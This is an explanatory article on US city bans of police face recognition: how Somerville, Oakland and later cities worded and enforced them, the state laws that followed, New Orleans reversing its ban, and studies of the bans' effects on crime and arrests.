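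Predictive policing software uses existing data to forecast where crime will happen or who is likely to be involved. The council objected that arrest data can reflect racist policing, so the forecasts send officers back to the same neighborhoods. The ban covers forecasts about places and people, but police may still use software that only maps past crimes. Santa Cruz, California, had banned its police from using predictive policing in June 2020, and EFF described Oakland as the largest city to have done so.

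The amendment also changed the annual reports that staff write on approved surveillance technology, such as license plate readers. The reports must now identify the race of each person subject to the technology, which could show whether police use it more on some groups than on others. But staff may have to collect more personal information to do this, so the commission can waive the requirement if the work or the intrusion on privacy would outweigh the benefit.

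The council tightened its bans but relaxed some of the oversight of other technology. City staff no longer need the council's permission to accept state or federal money for technology it has already approved. A department can also hold back new reports on its existing technology until the commission has finished with the reports it already has.

### Lawsuits and discipline

Both ordinances let individuals sue to enforce them, which is called a private right of action. Any person can ask a court to declare that the city is breaking the law and order it to stop, whether or not the city has searched for that person's face. If the plaintiff wins, the city pays the legal fees, so a resident without much money has a better chance of finding a lawyer. Unlike San Francisco's, neither ordinance gives the city 30 days to correct the problem before a suit.

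People whose own information the city has obtained or used unlawfully can also claim damages. They receive compensation for their actual loss or a minimum sum, whichever is more. In Somerville the minimum is the greater of $1,000 and $100 per violation:

- 3 violations: 3 × $100 = $300, so the minimum is $1,000.
- 25 violations: 25 × $100 = $2,500, so the minimum is $2,500.

Damages of $100 per violation exceed $1,000 only after the tenth violation. Somerville's sentence is awkward enough that a plaintiff might claim $1,000 for every violation, but a court should reject that reading because the $100 figure would then never apply.

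Oakland uses the same figures but counts days instead of violations, so the minimum is $1,000 for three days and $2,500 for 25 days. If the police search for one person 25 times in a single day, the minimum is $2,500 in Somerville and $1,000 in Oakland. If they run one search and keep the result for a year, the minimum is $36,500 in Oakland. In Somerville it could be only $1,000, because it is unclear from the ordinance whether keeping a record for a year is one violation or many.

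These sums are small for one person but can grow quickly with real-time use. If a city scanned 500 people at a demonstration and all of them sued, it would owe at least $500,000. The city, not the officer responsible, would pay. Officers face discipline, which in both cities can range from retraining to dismissal. Oakland must also follow its union agreements when it disciplines officers.

Somerville's suppression clause applies only to proceedings before bodies "subject to the jurisdiction of the City of Somerville", and the criminal courts belong to the state. The clause could keep a face recognition match, and any evidence the match led to, out of a city licensing or disciplinary hearing, but a state judge trying someone for robbery would not have to exclude either. On the night of the vote, VentureBeat reported that the ordinance outlawed face recognition evidence in "criminal investigations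 or legal proceedings". The ban does stop city police from using such evidence in their investigations, but the report overstated its effect on legal proceedings.

The same clause requires the city to delete unlawfully obtained data when it is discovered, with no exception for evidence that might clear a suspect. If a search pointed to someone else, the defendant's lawyer would want to see the result. GovTech reported that the final version includes a provision preserving rights under state and federal law, which might protect the defendant in such a case.

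All of these remedies depend on someone discovering the violation. A person whose photograph the police have searched will not usually know, and Somerville's ban does not require the city to log violations or notify anyone. Oakland's staff have to report unsolicited matches to a public meeting, but the report must not include personally identifiable information, so the people concerned may not learn that they have a claim. An officer who deliberately ran a forbidden search would have a strong reason not to report it. Oakland's oversight ordinance helps somewhat by protecting employees who disclose violations and voiding vendor nondisclosure agreements that conflict with its rules.

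## The bans that followed and what became of them

Berkeley, California, was the fourth American city to ban government use of face recognition, according to EFF. Its council voted on October 15, 2019. Other cities followed in quick succession until the end of 2021, when the movement stalled. These are the main local laws:

| City | Passed | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, California | October 15, 2019, 9–0 | Ban | No repeal reported |
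| Brookline, Massachusetts | December 2019 | Ban | No repeal reported |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | December 19, 2019 | Ban, with a council review after three years | In the city code |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | January 13, 2020, 9–0 | Ban | No repeal reported |
| Springfield, Massachusetts | February 2020 | Ban | No repeal reported |
| Boston, Massachusetts | June 24, 2020, unanimous | Ban, with an exception for other agencies' systems | No repeal reported |
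| Santa Cruz, California | June 2020 | Ban unless the council approves | In the city code in October 2025 |
| Portland, Oregon | September 9, 2020, unanimous | Separate bans for the city and for private businesses | Business ban in the city code in 2026 |
| New Orleans, Louisiana | December 17, 2020, 6–1 | Ban | Loosened in July 2022 |
| Minneapolis, Minnesota | February 12, 2021 | Ban, with narrow exceptions | No repeal reported |

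Fight for the Future counted 22 bans on police use of facial recognition by March 2023, one by the state of Vermont and the rest by local governments elsewhere, Governing reported. Fewer were in force, because the count includes at least one ban that a city later eased. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* gives roughly 18 cities by the end of 2020, five more municipalities in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023, for a total of about 23. The totals may differ because a law like Santa Cruz's, which lets the council approve a product by resolution, is hard to classify.

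### How the model spread

Councils borrowed much of their wording from one another, so a small city could pass a ban without drafting one from scratch. Berkeley's *Ordinance No. 7,676-N.S* and Santa Cruz's *Surveillance technology ordinance* (2020) both define face recognition as an "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying ..." by the face. Both excuse the "inadvertent or unintentional" receipt of results, as Oakland's law does. Northampton's definition shares Somerville's phrase about "capturing information about an individual".

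In Massachusetts, the ACLU's state branch campaigned city by city, and eight municipalities had bans by December 2021, when Worcester passed one. In October 2019, the branch ran a test in which face recognition software misidentified 27 professional athletes from New England. Players from the Patriots and the Celtics later joined its call for regulation, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. The test made the risk of error easy to understand but, like the ACLU's 2018 test on members of Congress, it does not show how often police searches produce errors.

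Cambridge's councilors relied more on examples of misuse elsewhere. According to GBH, Marc McGovern said he had "tremendous faith" in the city's police but cited the Chinese government's targeting of protesters in Hong Kong and the sharing of Florida driver's license photos with immigration authorities and the FBI.

In June 2020, just before Boston's council voted, the ACLU of Michigan's complaint about the arrest of Robert Williams became public, according to ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020). Detroit police had arrested Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and two young daughters because of a false match. Supporters of bans could now cite the arrest of an innocent person as well as laboratory error rates. The council is unlikely to have written its ordinance in response, though. City of Boston's *City Council votes to ban the use of face surveillance* gives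 racial bias as a reason and adds that the city was about to upgrade its video analysis software.

Boston also voted during the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Some police agencies ran images from racial justice demonstrations through face recognition and made arrests, and Insurance Journal (2022) reported that cities and states then moved to limit the technology. Boston, Santa Cruz, Easthampton, Pittsburgh, Portland and New Orleans passed laws between June and December 2020. But five of the eight Massachusetts bans came before the protests, so the protests probably sped up a campaign that was already succeeding.

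### How the wording changed

Northampton's ordinance (City of Northampton, 2019) is much shorter than Somerville's. It forbids city officials from spending city resources to obtain, retain, access or use a face surveillance system, and has no exceptions. Somerville and Oakland also ban information that comes from such a system, which Northampton's ordinance doesn't mention.

That omission soon caused a dispute. Northampton's police chief, Jody Kasper, said that the department could use face recognition results from other agencies and from businesses, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, replied that officers may not spend any resources on the technology, including their time. Marlow's reading is better when an officer asks for a search, because the officer is using paid time to gain access to a system.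 Kasper has a stronger case when the department receives a name it didn't request. A clause on information like Somerville's would have settled the matter.

The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities, including Northampton, where officials said police could still use facial recognition results from outside sources. In most of the six, the council had written the exception into the law. Pittsburgh's ordinance does not affect databases and technology that another government entity operates. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ordinance under protest, said, "This does not stop facial recognition." Boston's ordinance has similar language, and an aide to Michelle Wu, the councilor who wrote it, confirmed that the city's police might have access to facial recognition through other agencies. This exception is large in Massachusetts because the main face recognition systems belonged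 to the state.

The six cities also differed on whether police could use face recognition from businesses. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could use face recognition that a business provided. Police in Easthampton said they could use another law enforcement agency's results but not a shop's.

Berkeley's ordinance contradicts itself. Staff who receive a match by accident must destroy it and may not use it "for any purpose", but a later sentence says nothing in the chapter limits its use in a criminal investigation. A detective would naturally rely on the later sentence, and the ordinance separately permits evidence about a specific crime if the city did not intentionally solicit that evidence.

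Minneapolis bars its police from running face recognition searches through partner agencies, such as the Hennepin County Sheriff's Office, or asking those agencies to run them, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. County records showed that the city's police had used the sheriff's system 237 times in five years, or about once a week, so the ban took away a tool that detectives were using. Private companies may still use face recognition in the city, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Mpls City Council approves restrictions* (2021).

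Portland passed two ordinances. The one for city bureaus took effect in September 2020, and the one for businesses on January 1, 2021, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Portland Becomes First Jurisdiction to Ban Certain Uses of Facial Recognition* (2021). The business ordinance goes further than Somerville's and Oakland's bans, which don't stop shops from scanning their customers. People can sue violators for up to $1,000 per day in damages, according to Perkins Coie's *Time to Face the Country’s Strictest Facial Recognition Law* (2020).

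Businesses resisted Portland's ban. The Markup reported that Amazon spent $12,000 on lobbying in the city, where it had never lobbied before. The Portland Business Alliance asked for exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers and others. The council granted an exception for uses that federal, state or local law requires, which covers Customs and Border Protection at the airport. Portland's city code still contains the rule for businesses, in *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*.

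Santa Cruz's council can approve face recognition if it finds that the technology meets peer-reviewed scientific standards, protects civil liberties and "will not perpetuate bias". These findings are harder to make than those an ordinary surveillance oversight ordinance requires, but a majority that wants the technology can make them by resolution, without repealing the law.

### State laws

In 2019, California's legislature passed AB 1215, a three-year moratorium, starting January 1, 2020, on police use of face recognition with body cameras. As a result, San Diego Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition Devices* (2019) ordered all members of the force to stop using the face recognition app on their department phones on that date. The moratorium expired at the start of 2023. Its expiry affected San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley less because their own bans have no end date and cover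 far more than body cameras.

In Massachusetts, the campaign for a statewide moratorium ended in a compromise. A December 2020 police reform law set limited rules on face recognition, effective July 2021, and created a commission to study the subject. The Markup reported that Governor Charlie Baker had insisted on exceptions before he would sign the law. The commission recommended further legislation in March 2022, and in January 2023 lawmakers introduced a bill based on its recommendations. The ACLU of Massachusetts' timeline ends with that bill.

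In 2021, Virginia barred local and campus police, though not the state police, from buying or using face recognition without express authorization, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. Lawmakers voted to lift the ban in March 2022, eight months after it took effect. Its replacement, SB 741, became law on April 27. The bill passed the Republican-controlled House with 54 votes and the Democratic-controlled Senate with 27, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), and most members of each party supported it in both chambers.

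SB 741 allows police to use facial recognition to try to identify victims, witnesses, unidentified bodies and people they reasonably suspect of a crime, but not for surveillance. The software must have a true positive rate of at least 98 percent in NIST's tests, according to Plural's *SB 741* (2022). That requirement limits missed matches but not false matches like the one that led to Williams's arrest.

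Lifting Virginia's ban had little visible effect. No police department in the state reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). The agency then surveyed 199 local and campus forces. Of the 154 that gave usable replies, 151 said they had not used the technology. The most common reasons were a lack of money (67 forces) and never having considered it (57). Only eight cited the state's policy and reporting rules.

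Three forces in the survey later admitted using face recognition, but none of them had reported it. Two relied on an exception for continuing investigations, and the third didn't know about the reporting requirement. Other forces may also have used it without reporting it.

### New Orleans changes its mind

New Orleans passed its ban a month after the news site The Lens revealed that the city's police had used face recognition for years while denying it. Detectives had been sending requests to the state police. Police superintendent Shaun Ferguson told the council he hadn't known his department had access, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). The council had already removed from the ordinance a system of approvals and regular reports for all city surveillance.

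Homicides in New Orleans then rose. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) reported 67 percent more over two years than in the previous two. Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police asked for the technology back. At the hearing, a police official admitted that he didn't know whether face recognition had led to any arrests or convictions before the ban, according to Coda Story. The council nevertheless voted on July 21, 2022, to allow it for certain crimes. *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* (Myers) gives the vote as 4–2. The Lens reported 5–2, which cannot be right because only six of the seven council members were present.

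Two weeks later the council added limits, described in The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Police may not use facial recognition to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults, and they must report their requests and any arrests to a council committee every quarter. The sponsors also wanted a judge to approve each request, but dropped that requirement when the judges said they didn't understand the technology well enough.

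The reports provide limited evidence on the police's claim that the ban had been holding back murder investigations. The police used face recognition 13 times from October 2022 to July 2023. According to Biometric Update, the searches produced possible identities in five cases, two of which were bad matches, and led to no arrests. Thirteen searches are too few to show that the technology is useless, but the results don't support the police's claim.

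A larger dispute arose over cameras that the city doesn't own. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, had more than 200 face recognition cameras in New Orleans and until recently sent officers live alerts about people on its lists. In 2025 two council members proposed an ordinance to authorize wider police use of the technology. One of them, Oliver Thomas, withdrew it that August, and the 2022 rules still applied in September, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

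Detroit reduced its facial recognition searches without a ban. After three misidentifications led to lawsuits, the city changed its police rules under a 2024 settlement. Police ran nine searches in 2025, 91 percent fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

### Breaches and federal searches

Some police officers have broken the bans. The Washington Post found in 2024 that police had sought at least five prohibited face searches in San Francisco and 13 in Austin, Texas, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

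The true number is hard to know because police often leave face recognition out of their reports. The Markup reported that officers in Miami, which had no ban, used it to arrest protesters but wrote only that they had identified them by "investigative means". The protesters' lawyers learned from journalists that police had used face recognition. Boston's city government said in 2020 that it did not use the technology, but according to *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), public records obtained by the ACLU described numerous uses by Boston detectives.

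City bans do not bind federal agents. Seven federal law enforcement agencies ran about 60,000 face searches between 2018 and April 2023, according to a government audit cited in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). That total is national and does not show how many searches concerned people in cities with bans. The bans also did not stop the technology from spreading elsewhere. The same paper estimates that police in 32 percent of US jurisdictions used face recognition in 2025, with a range of 25 to 56 percent, up from 20 percent in a 2020 sample of 268 cities.

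### Effects on crime and arrests

Taliaferro's undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia is one of the few studies of the bans themselves. It uses a difference-in-differences design to study the eight Massachusetts bans, comparing the change in crime in places that passed a ban with the change over the same period in places that did not. Taliaferro found no statistically significant effect on most crimes, but property damage rose after the bans and vehicle theft fell.

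Those two exceptions are weak evidence. If face recognition deterred criminals, a ban should have increased both offenses. A study that tests many kinds of crime will also produce some significant results by chance. And since police in Boston, Northampton and Easthampton believed they could still get results from other agencies, the bans may have changed too little to show up in crime figures.

Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, fell significantly after full bans, by similar amounts across races and genders. The fall is consistent with detectives losing a useful tool. But most of the bans date from 2019 to 2021, when the pandemic and the protests disrupted policing everywhere. Comparing cities with and without bans corrects for this only if the disruption affected both groups equally,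 and it may have been worse than average in the large, liberal cities that passed bans.

Research on cities that adopted face recognition is more favorable to the police, but the findings on racial disparities conflict. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found lower rates of homicide and felony violence after adoption, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offenses. In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. A comparison from a single year can't show whether the disparity came before the software. The longer study is better able to address this, but departments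 may also buy other equipment and change their tactics when they adopt face recognition, which could affect the results.

Neither study measures the effects of a ban. Oakland and San Francisco said in 2019 that they had hardly used face recognition, and a city that hardly uses it loses few solved cases by banning it.

### Newer disputes over surveillance

By late 2026 several of these cities were arguing about other technology, mainly license plate readers, which record passing vehicles' plates and check them against police databases. Boston has had a surveillance oversight ordinance since 2021, but its police repeatedly acquired and used tools without the council's permission, according to *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* (Miller, 2026). The department's report for 2025 disclosed that police had monitored social media without approval, and that Flock,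 a company whose plate readers they were testing, had mistakenly opened Boston's data to law enforcement across the country. The police ended the Flock trial.

In September 2026 Councilor Ben Weber filed amendments that all but one of his colleagues signed. The amendments would require police to tell the council within 30 days of using a new technology in an emergency, and to disclose how many plate readers they had and where. In November police officials asked the council to approve a $13 million federal grant, part of it for surveillance technology, according to *Councilors, community activists grill police, city on surveillance technology* (Miller, 2026).

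Oakland's council approved a contract for Flock's license plate readers in December 2025. The city's 2021 ban on biometric surveillance does not cover plate readers, which still require case-by-case approval.

The city council of New Bedford, Massachusetts, passed a temporary ordinance in September 2026 that kept the city's Flock cameras switched off, and Councilor Shane Burgo said he wanted regulation, not a permanent ban, according to Lennon (2026), in *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*. Mayor Jon Mitchell vetoed the ordinance and in November proposed his own rules, which he said could be "the national model". An ACLU lawyer disagreed, according to Bianchi (2026), in *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*.

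Somerville's councilors introduced a draft ordinance in November 2026 on the city's use of artificial intelligence. It would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions, according to *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* (Cortez, 2026).
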